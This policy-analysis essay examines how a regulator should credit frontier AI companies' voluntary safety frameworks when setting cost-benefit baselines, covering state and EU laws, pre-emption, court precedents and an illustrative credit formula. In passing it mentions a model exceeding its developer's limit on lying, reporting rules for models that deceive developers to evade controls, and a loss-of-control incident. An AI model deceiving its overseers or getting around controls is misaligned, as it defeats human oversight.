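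The amendment weakened the Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban, which was the only provision that would have limited risk independently of the company's own policy.

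The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to follow a published framework from January 1, 2028, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied and where it departed from the requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

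These audits could give an analyst a regular outside judgement of whether companies follow their own procedures, which the offshore drilling regulator lacked for years. They also go beyond the September 2026 accord, whose auditors report to each company's board. But the first reports will not appear until 2028, and if a framework is vague, a finding of full compliance tells an analyst little about risk.

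Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that all three state laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people can use in the state. In effect, this covers every major frontier developer. The firm says only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

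Under the revenue test, a company that trains a very capable model but earns less than $500 million a year needs no framework, though it must still publish a report about the model and report incidents. A company that gives away its model's weights may earn little from it, however dangerous the model is. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require further laws. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which should at least settle which companies the framework duties cover.

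### The European duties

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

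A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can show that it complies. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and set their risk thresholds in advance. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

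A signatory may revise its framework, as companies may under the American state laws, but the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks applies whatever the framework says. The European Commission can find a company's measures inadequate and demand changes or restrict the model. The EU duties could therefore support stringency and durability as well as adherence, depending on how strictly the Commission applies them.

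| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers with over $500m in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Signatories of the code with a systemic-risk model |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
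| May the company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Yes, but it must still reduce systemic risks |

A U.S. agency can count the European duties only to the extent that they protect Americans. Stronger security for model weights protects Americans because weights stolen in one place can be used anywhere. A filter on users' requests might not protect them, since a company could run it only for European customers. Most companies will probably run one system everywhere because that is simpler, but the analyst should check this before counting the filter.

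### What a duty to follow one's own policy is worth

State law supports a higher estimate of adherence. A company that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty, and from 2028 an auditor may detect the violation. If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's published limit on lying, California could have sued, provided xAI met the revenue and computing thresholds. But xAI could also have raised the limit and published a justification, or changed the framework to exempt coding models, which it said the limit already excluded.

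The state laws make it likely that a large developer will have a framework for as long as the laws last, but not that the framework will keep the same safeguards. For example, an analyst can be fairly confident that a covered company will publish thresholds in 2030, but has no legal reason to expect them to match its current ones.

A legal duty may even lead a company to promise less. Suppose a voluntary framework would remove 50 per cent of the risk if fully kept, and the company keeps 80 per cent of it, which removes 40 per cent of the risk. Once breaches carry a penalty, the company keeps 95 per cent of its framework, but its lawyers cut the framework back to measures that would remove only 40 per cent of the risk if fully kept. The framework now removes 38 per cent of the risk, slightly less than before.

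There is no clear evidence that this has happened. Anthropic divided its policy into firm commitments and public targets less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons for the change. If only OpenAI's separate document on legal requirements counts as its framework under the law, the company could depart from the Preparedness Framework without breaking its duty to comply. The ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk might still apply if OpenAI hid the departure.

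State law therefore reduces the added effect of some possible federal requirements much more than others. A federal rule requiring large developers to publish a framework would add almost nothing to the baseline. If a federal rule required yearly audits, Illinois law would already account for most of the benefits and costs for large developers from 2028. A fixed standard for protecting model weights, or a ban on releasing models without adequate safeguards, would still add whatever the companies would not have done by choice.

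OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Companies have little reason to oppose a law that requires them to keep promises they are already keeping and can still revise.

### The enforcement record so far

By December 2026, only California's framework duty and the EU's rules were in force. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the California law, SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint does not establish a breach, and only the Attorney General can sue under the law. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

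The incident reports that companies must file will be less informative than readers might expect. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it. The state's yearly summaries, starting in January 2027, will combine the reports and remove the companies' names.

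Some better evidence will go to state governments but stay confidential. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, usually every three months, and New York and Illinois impose similar duties. New York's law lets the office that receives the summaries share them with other government bodies. A federal agency preparing a rule could ask for them, and they might show whether a company's safeguards were working.

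### What pre-emption would do to the baseline

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Illinois passed its law seven months after this one. But a court or Congress could still end the state duties, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

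Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under a uniform national standard designed to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

If Congress passed such a law and told an agency to write the detailed rules, the agency would have to choose a baseline. It could use the world before the federal law, with the state laws in force, or the world after it, with only the companies' promises left. Suppose the promises alone would prevent $300 million of harm a year, and the promises and state laws together $400 million. The table shows the estimated benefits of two possible federal rules that replace the state laws.

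| Baseline | Strong rule, preventing $600m of harm | Weak rule, preventing $350m of harm |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in force | $200m | –$50m |
| State laws already overridden | $300m | $50m |

The weak rule makes the public worse off when the baseline includes the state laws, but it looks beneficial when the baseline omits them, because the agency then credits the rule with replacing protection that the federal law had just removed. The 2023 circular, now withdrawn, would normally have led the agency to use the world without the new statute as its baseline, but the 2003 text lets it present baselines both with and without the statute.

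The agency must also use the same baseline for costs and benefits. Suppose companies spend $40 million a year complying with state laws, and a federal rule replaces those laws. The agency can count the $40 million as a saving only if the baseline includes the state laws. It must then measure the rule's benefits against that baseline too, rather than as if the states had never acted.

If the state laws ended as soon as the President signed the bill, and the agency took three years to finish its rule, the companies' own promises would be the main U.S. safeguard in the meantime. A company could then drop its framework altogether, which the state laws would have prevented. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal rule was ready.

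Even without pre-emption, a federal rule could still take over some state duties. Illinois will let a developer satisfy its Act by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, including equivalent audits. California and New York offer something similar for incident reports only. If a developer used this option, the federal rule would replace a cost the developer was already paying.

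### American Equity v. SEC

An agency that left state protection out of its analysis could lose its rule in court, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did with its rule on fixed indexed annuities. These are insurance contracts that pay a return linked to a stock index, usually with a guaranteed minimum. The D.C. Circuit's *American Equity Investment Life Insurance v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (2009) explains that only state insurance law had applied to these annuities. In December 2008 the SEC adopted Rule 151A, which treated them as securities and required sellers to register them and disclose more to buyers, and insurers sued.

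The law required the SEC to consider how the rule would affect efficiency, competition and capital formation. The SEC argued that better disclosure would help buyers choose and make sellers compete. The court accepted that the SEC could reasonably classify the annuities as securities, but found the SEC's economic reasoning inadequate. The SEC had not assessed how much price information and disclosure state law already provided, so it could not know whether its rule would increase competition. It had also failed to determine whether existing rules protected buyers well enough for them to make informed decisions.

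The court first left the rule in place while sending it back for a fuller analysis. It struck the rule down on July 12, 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 151A and Annuities*. The 2011 law review article *Deference to the Rulemaker, Not to the Rule* attributes the outcome to flaws in the cost-benefit analysis but argues that the court took an expansive view of the agency's power. The SEC lost because its analysis lacked a baseline, even though the court agreed that it had the authority to act.

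The SEC had also argued that the rule would help competition by making the law clearer. The court replied that an agency could say that of any rule. Supporters of a national AI standard have a better argument, because replacing several overlapping state laws with one could save money. An agency would still need to estimate the saving and weigh it against any protection people would lose.

The case has limits as a precedent for AI. It depended on a statute that names the effects the SEC must consider, and another agency might work under a law that requires less. Executive Order 12866 does not itself give companies a right to sue over a poor analysis. But courts can overturn any arbitrary rule, and if an agency defends a rule by its benefits, they may check how it measured those benefits.

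The court required the SEC to assess whether state insurance law protected buyers well enough, but did not decide that question itself. An agency regulating frontier AI would have to make the same assessment of SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, with far less evidence, since state insurance regulators had supervised annuities for years. Although the decision did not concern voluntary promises, California now requires companies to follow their frameworks, so an agency must examine what those frameworks contain to assess state protection properly.

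## Working out how much credit frontier safety frameworks should get

No federal agency appears to have published a regulatory impact analysis that estimates how much credit frontier AI developers' safety frameworks should get. The September 2026 accord and the government's review of new models did not need one, because neither is a regulation. An analyst making such an estimate in December 2026 would have to start from the older cases and the developers' short record. The table compares them on the four factors and on observability, which is how easily outsiders can check what the companies do.

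| Case | Coverage | Stringency | Adherence | Durability | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | Over 99% of the market | Low: slow speeds, no pedestrians | About 90% at the deadline, nearly full a year later | Good so far | High: anyone can inspect a car |
| Portable generators (G300) | Open to all makers | High: 87% fewer deaths in simulations | 30% of sales | Untested without the threat of a rule | High: CPSC can buy and test them |
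| Offshore drilling | At least 64% of production in 2009 | Unknown | Barely measured | Reported uptake fell after 1998 | Low: surveys and a voluntary form |
| AI companies' Seoul pledge | Most leading developers | Each company sets its own | 10 of 16 published a framework within 19 months | Companies may revise | Mixed: public texts, mostly hidden practice |
| Anthropic's framework | One developer | Clear for filters, vaguer for later safeguards | Filters in place, small lapses in testing | Promise to pause lasted 29 months | Improving: evaluators inside since October 2026 |
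| OpenAI's framework | One developer | Undefined for the most dangerous models | Disputed in February 2026, stronger since August | Same text since April 2025, but under revision | Improving: agreements with evaluators since November 2026 |

The braking commitment fell short on stringency and the generator standard on adherence, a difference that a single overall grade would hide.

When it is hard to observe whether a company follows its safety framework, the range of plausible estimates is wider, but the difficulty is not evidence that the company isn't following it. A company's silence should count against it when it could easily and safely show what it does, but companies often can't do this for the security of model weights.

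### A formula for the credit

The formula below comes from no agency's guidance. It is a simple way to combine the factors, beginning with the credit, k:

k = coverage × adherence × durability

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. They multiply because a safeguard reduces risk only where a company has promised it, carries it out and has not yet dropped it. Stringency enters separately, as the size of the reduction:

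Yearly risk avoided by the rule = R × (m × e_r − k × e_v)

R is the yearly chance of a catastrophe if no company had safeguards. The rule would remove a share e_r of that risk if every company complied fully, and m is the actual compliance rate. The promised measures would remove a share e_v if every company had made the promise and kept it. The formula subtracts the risk reduction companies would achieve anyway from the reduction they would achieve under the rule.

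The formula assumes that the rule replaces the promised measures. If a rule covered only the security of model weights, companies would probably keep their filters against weapons requests with or without it, so the filters should be left out of e_v.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that R is 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year. The rule would remove 60 per cent of the risk if fully applied, the promises would remove 40 per cent, and companies would comply with 95 per cent of the rule. At 95 per cent compliance, the rule would cost $950 million a year, and full voluntary effort by every company would cost $600 million. The analyst subtracts the part of the $600 million that companies would spend anyway from the rule's $950 million cost.

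| | Promises fully kept | Promises discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage × adherence × durability | 0.9 × 1 × 1 | 0.9 × 2/3 × 1/2 |
| Credit (k) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Yearly risk avoided by the rule | 0.00021 | 0.00045 |
| Extra cost of the rule per year | $410m | $770m |
| Break-even harm | $1.95 trillion | $1.71 trillion |

The break-even harm is how costly a catastrophe would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. It equals the rule's extra cost divided by the risk it avoids. Cutting the credit from 0.9 to 0.3 more than doubles the risk the rule avoids, but it also nearly doubles the rule's cost, so the break-even harm falls by only about an eighth. Raising the credit from 0 to 1 would increase the break-even harm only from $1.67 trillion to $2.06 trillion. It rises because the promised measures reduce slightly more risk per dollar than the rule as a whole, so crediting them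 leaves the rule with the more expensive reductions.

An analyst who discounted the promises when estimating benefits but forgot to do so for costs would divide $410 million by 0.00045 and get $0.91 trillion. That is about half the correct figure, so the rule would seem worthwhile for too small a catastrophe. Federal guidance quoted by the Mercatus Center describes a similar error, in which an analyst wrongly assumes that technology will not change without a rule and so overstates both the rule's benefits and its costs.

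Credit has a much larger effect on the size of the net benefits. If a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the rule's net benefits are $640 million a year with a credit of 0.9 and $1.48 billion with a credit of 0.3. Both are positive, but the difference would matter to an agency comparing the rule with other uses of its time.

### What evidence should move each factor

Coverage depends on which companies can build dangerous models, so it can change without anyone signing or breaking a promise. It falls if a developer with no framework releases a model as capable as the leaders' models. The New York and Illinois lists of large developers will miss smaller companies, so the analyst also needs capability tests of models from developers not on the lists.

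Evidence on adherence varies widely in quality. A finding by an evaluator with access to internal systems should count for more than a company's published description of its procedures, and keeping a safeguard that delayed a valuable product should count for more than keeping one that required no sacrifice. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If auditors checked twelve randomly chosen decisions and found that the company had followed its framework in eight, the natural estimate of its adherence rate would be about 67%, but a reasonable range would be about 43% to 83%.

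To estimate durability, the analyst can start with the chance that a company drops or weakens a measure in any given year. If that chance is 15 per cent, the measure will be in force for just over half of a ten-year period on average, which is roughly the durability of 1/2 in the example. A clause that lets the company match a weaker competitor should raise the yearly chance, and so should a high running cost, such as the computing power used for monitoring. A legal duty or equipment the company has already paid for should lower the chance.

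The average also depends on when the risk is greatest. Suppose the chance of dropping the measure is still 15 per cent, but R grows by 30 per cent a year as models improve. More of the risk then falls in the later years, when the company is less likely to still have the measure in place. Weighting each year by its risk lowers durability from 0.54 to 0.38.

An analyst should not count the same evidence twice. For example, the dispute over OpenAI's misalignment safeguards is a reason to lower either stringency or adherence, depending on who is right, but not both by the full amount. Similarly, once the analyst has rewritten e_v to match Anthropic's current policy, the estimate is already lower because the company dropped its promise to pause. The analyst can still use that change as evidence about how long the current promises will last.

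Analysts also need evidence for m, the rate of compliance with the rule. EPA tells its analysts to base it on how the industry has complied with related rules. If the industry has never been regulated, they should look at compliance with similar rules by similar companies. EPA also warns against assuming poor compliance in the baseline and full compliance under every new rule, because analysts would then credit a series of rules with the same actions.

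That warning matters when a company falls short because a safeguard is hard to build, since making the safeguard compulsory would not remove the difficulty. If the companies in the example complied with only two-thirds of the rule, as they did with their promises, the risk avoided at a credit of 0.3 would be 0.00028 a year instead of 0.00045. A higher m is easier to defend if companies broke their promises because of competition, since a rule would bind their competitors too.

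### Setting the credit company by company

The formula works best for one company at a time. Suppose two companies each account for half the risk. One has an adherence and a durability of 0.9, so its credit is 0.81. The other has 0.3 on both, so its credit is 0.09. The industry's credit is the average of the two, 0.45. Averaging adherence and durability across the companies first would give 0.6 for each, and multiplying those would give 0.36. That is too low because careful companies tend to do well on both factors.

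An analyst who works company by company doesn't need to estimate coverage separately. The analyst multiplies adherence by durability for each company and weights the result by the company's share of the risk. A company with no promise gets a credit of 0. Estimating the risk shares is still the difficult part, since market share can be misleading.

The credit should also differ between measures, because companies tend to keep the cheap ones. Suppose that the promised risk reduction is 0.4, of which filters provide 0.25 at a cost of $100 million and security for model weights provides 0.15 at a cost of $500 million. If the filters get a credit of 0.9 and companies abandon the security, the promises remove 22.5 per cent of the risk, but companies spend only $90 million on them. The rule then costs an extra $860 million, and the break-even harm is $2.49 trillion.

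An analyst who used one average credit of 0.56 instead of the two separate credits would find the same reduction in risk but an extra cost of only about $613 million, which gives a break-even harm of $1.78 trillion. That error is larger than the effect of moving a single credit from 0 to 1, so finding out which measures companies keep is more useful than refining one overall score.

### When to report several baselines

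The risk avoided is linear in k, so an analyst who considers 0.3 and 0.9 equally likely can use 0.6 and get the right average, as long as R is the same in both cases. But R may differ, because a race between developers could weaken safeguards and also make catastrophe more likely.

Suppose the industry is equally likely to be careful, with R at 0.0005 and a credit of 0.9, or racing, with R at 0.0015 and a credit of 0.3. The rule then avoids an average risk of 0.00039 a year. Averaging R and the credit first gives 0.00033, which understates the rule's benefit because the promises are least reliable when the risk is highest. Using a separate baseline for each case avoids this error.

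Separate baselines also make sense when a legal event would change the answer, such as Congress overriding the state laws that require companies to follow their frameworks. For ordinary uncertainty about a factor, EPA prefers a sensitivity analysis that tests both higher and lower values. It warns that equally weighted results quickly become too numerous to interpret easily, since three uncertain inputs with two values each produce eight estimates of net benefits.

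For a frontier AI rule, three baselines would probably be enough: companies keep their current practices, keep only the inexpensive measures, or let most safeguards lapse. EPA recommends probability distributions only where analysts have data to support them. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and about three years of history, so a simulation that drew thousands of values for adherence would look more precise than the evidence allows.

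If the rule passes with every plausible credit, or fails with every one, the agency can use one main baseline and report the switch point. In the first example, the credit affects the decision only if the analyst puts the cost of a catastrophe between $1.67 trillion and $2.06 trillion. The rule fails below that range and passes above it, whatever the credit.

### Objections

If credit shrinks a rule's benefits, companies have a reason to make promises in order to defeat the rule. Generator makers and offshore operators both offered voluntary standards when regulators were considering rules, and MMS did not write its rule for years. In the example, raising the credit from 0 to 0.9 cuts the risk the rule avoids by 63 per cent, but it also cuts the cost by 57 per cent, so a promise alone would rarely make a rule's costs exceed its benefits.

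Fixed costs make this more likely, as they did with the cut-off switches. If the rule also required reporting and inspection costing $200 million a year, the break-even harm would rise from $2.02 trillion with no credit to $2.90 trillion with a credit of 0.9. A company that wanted to block such a rule would gain from making a promise it did not intend to keep for long.

The best protection is a baseline that assumes the agency has dropped the rule for good. Under that assumption, any safeguard that a company adopted only to keep a regulator away should get little credit.

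An agency could also delay a rule as long as companies meet published conditions, such as a minimum share of models passing an independent audit. MMS never said what share of operators would be satisfactory, so there was no clear test for them to fail. NHTSA took a firmer position in its 2024 rule, writing that voluntary measures "supplement rather than substitute for" its standards. That is a reasonable policy for a safety regulator, but for its baseline the agency still has to forecast what companies will do.

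Another objection is that discounting promises will discourage companies from making them. If an agency gives a careful framework a credit of 0.3, the company that wrote it may see little point in having done so. Anthropic, for example, replaced a promise it thought it could not keep with a more candid policy. A mechanical analyst would lower its credit for the change and give more to a rival that kept an ambitious text but quietly ignored it.

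This is a good reason to base the discount on practice as well as text. A company that announces a change to its policy should not automatically lose more credit than one whose policy was too vague to break. The analyst should also raise the credit for costly restraint, such as OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model, though perhaps only a little when the restraint follows a public failure.

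The baseline is a forecast, however, so the analyst cannot raise it to reward good frameworks. An agency that wants to encourage them can do so in the rule itself, for example by accepting an equivalent audit, as Illinois does. A discount may even improve companies' behaviour, because a company that opposes regulation benefits from a high credit and can earn one by letting outsiders check its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for common rules, so they may have less reason to want a high credit.

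The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has measured how much these safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe. R, e_r and e_v are all guesses. If the safeguards worked half as well as the example assumes, with the rule removing 30 per cent of the risk and the promises 20 per cent, the break-even harm would double to $3.9 trillion at a credit of 0.9 and $3.4 trillion at 0.3. If R were one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the break-even harm would be ten times as high. Either change affects the result far more than the choice between the two credits does.

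This uncertainty weakens the whole analysis, including the case for the rule, but it doesn't justify setting the credit for promises at 0 or 1. The agency can still say how large the risk and the effect of the safeguards would have to be for the rule to make sense, as BOEMRE did for offshore drilling using a single costly accident as its benchmark. It should spend more effort on testing safeguards than on refining the credit. The credit still affects the rule's counted cost and which safeguards to require, and analysts can estimate both effects without knowing the chance of a catastrophe.

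### What a court would expect

NHTSA's earlier experience with seat belts shows how closely courts examine forecasts of company behaviour. In 1977 the agency required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. It expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 per cent of cars and automatic belts in the rest, and estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers planned to use belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and people could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict significant benefits from the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

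The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) that the withdrawal was arbitrary. All nine justices faulted NHTSA for never considering requiring airbags alone, even though the agency still thought they worked. The Court did not dispute NHTSA's forecast of what carmakers would do.

The Court also found, by five votes to four, that NHTSA had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. Once a driver reattached such a belt, it would keep working automatically, so people who wore belts occasionally might wear them more often. The four dissenting justices thought the agency's explanation on this point was adequate.

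White accepted that agencies must often decide when the data do not settle a question. An agency may even withdraw a standard because of serious uncertainty, if the record supports this and the agency explains it. But it must explain the evidence it has and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", not just cite "substantial uncertainty". The Court was also willing to leave technical judgements to the agency, such as whether surveys of drivers who had chosen automatic belts applied to everyone.

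The seat belt forecast was about how companies would comply with a rule, while a baseline is about what they would do without one. The same reasoning applies because in both cases the agency bases a decision on a prediction of what companies will do. An agency would be vulnerable in court if it gave frontier frameworks no credit "because voluntary commitments are uncertain," or full credit because the companies had published them. It should explain which evidence led it to each factor, why it rejected other values, and whether the rule would still pass with them. A reasoned choice of 0.3 could survive in court even if the judges would have preferred 0.5.

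The agency has to put this reasoning in the rulemaking record, since White refused to consider explanations that lawyers supplied afterwards. It should also consider a narrower rule where the evidence suggests one. If developers were likely to keep their filters but abandon strong security, a security-only rule would be an obvious alternative, much as an airbag-only rule was in 1981.

The same standard applies when an agency repeals a safety rule. If an agency issued a rule on frontier AI and later withdrew it because the companies' frameworks had made it unnecessary, it would also have to justify its forecast that the rule was no longer needed. In *American Equity v. SEC*, by contrast, the agency lost because it had barely assessed the existing protection.

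### How credit changes a rule's cost under the ten-for-one order

The January 2025 executive order that brought back the 2003 version of Circular A-4 also tells agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and to offset the new one's costs. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025), then acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, explains how to count those costs and tells agencies to mostly follow Circular A-4 on baselines. Companies' voluntary spending therefore reduces the cost that an agency has to offset.

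In the example, the agency would have to find savings of $410 million a year if it gave the promises a credit of 0.9, and $770 million a year if it gave them 0.3. The guidance requires agencies to convert future costs into a present value at 7 per cent a year. Over ten years, the two streams of savings would be worth about $2.9 billion and $5.4 billion when the rule begins, so lowering the credit from 0.9 to 0.3 would add about $2.5 billion to the savings the agency needs.

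The order counts only costs, while the ordinary analysis under Executive Order 12866 weighs costs against benefits. Clark states that the order does not affect how agencies consider benefits. An agency could still be tempted to use a high credit in the cost-only test, to make a rule easier to offset, and a low credit in the ordinary analysis, to make the rule's benefits look larger. Doing both would repeat the error that produced the $0.91 trillion figure.

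The guidance also requires a rule that implements a new statute to use the world before the statute as its main baseline, both for the ten-for-one order and for the ordinary analysis. If Congress overrides the state AI laws and tells an agency to replace them, that baseline would therefore treat the state laws as still in force.

Some rules are exempt, but a frontier AI rule might not qualify. The national security exemption requires an analysis showing that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a binding regulation, the agency and OMB's review office must also agree that there is good cause to skip public notice and comment. A rule that went through notice and comment would probably fail that condition, however serious the threat from AI-assisted weapons. If the rule responded to an emergency or had an imminent deadline set by Congress, the agency could usually issue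 it first and find the savings later.

An agency also needs enough existing rules to repeal. A whole cabinet department counts as one agency, so an AI office inside the Commerce Department could rely on the department's other regulations. A new independent AI regulator would have none of its own and would need OMB's permission to use savings from another agency.

The credit would matter again if the government later repealed the rule. Agencies generally cannot claim larger savings from repealing a recent rule than the costs they originally projected, unless they have credible new evidence that they underestimated those costs. An agency that had given the frameworks a credit of 0.9 could normally claim no more than $410 million a year in savings from the repeal. To claim more, it would have to show that the companies would have spent less on safeguards without the rule than it had assumed.
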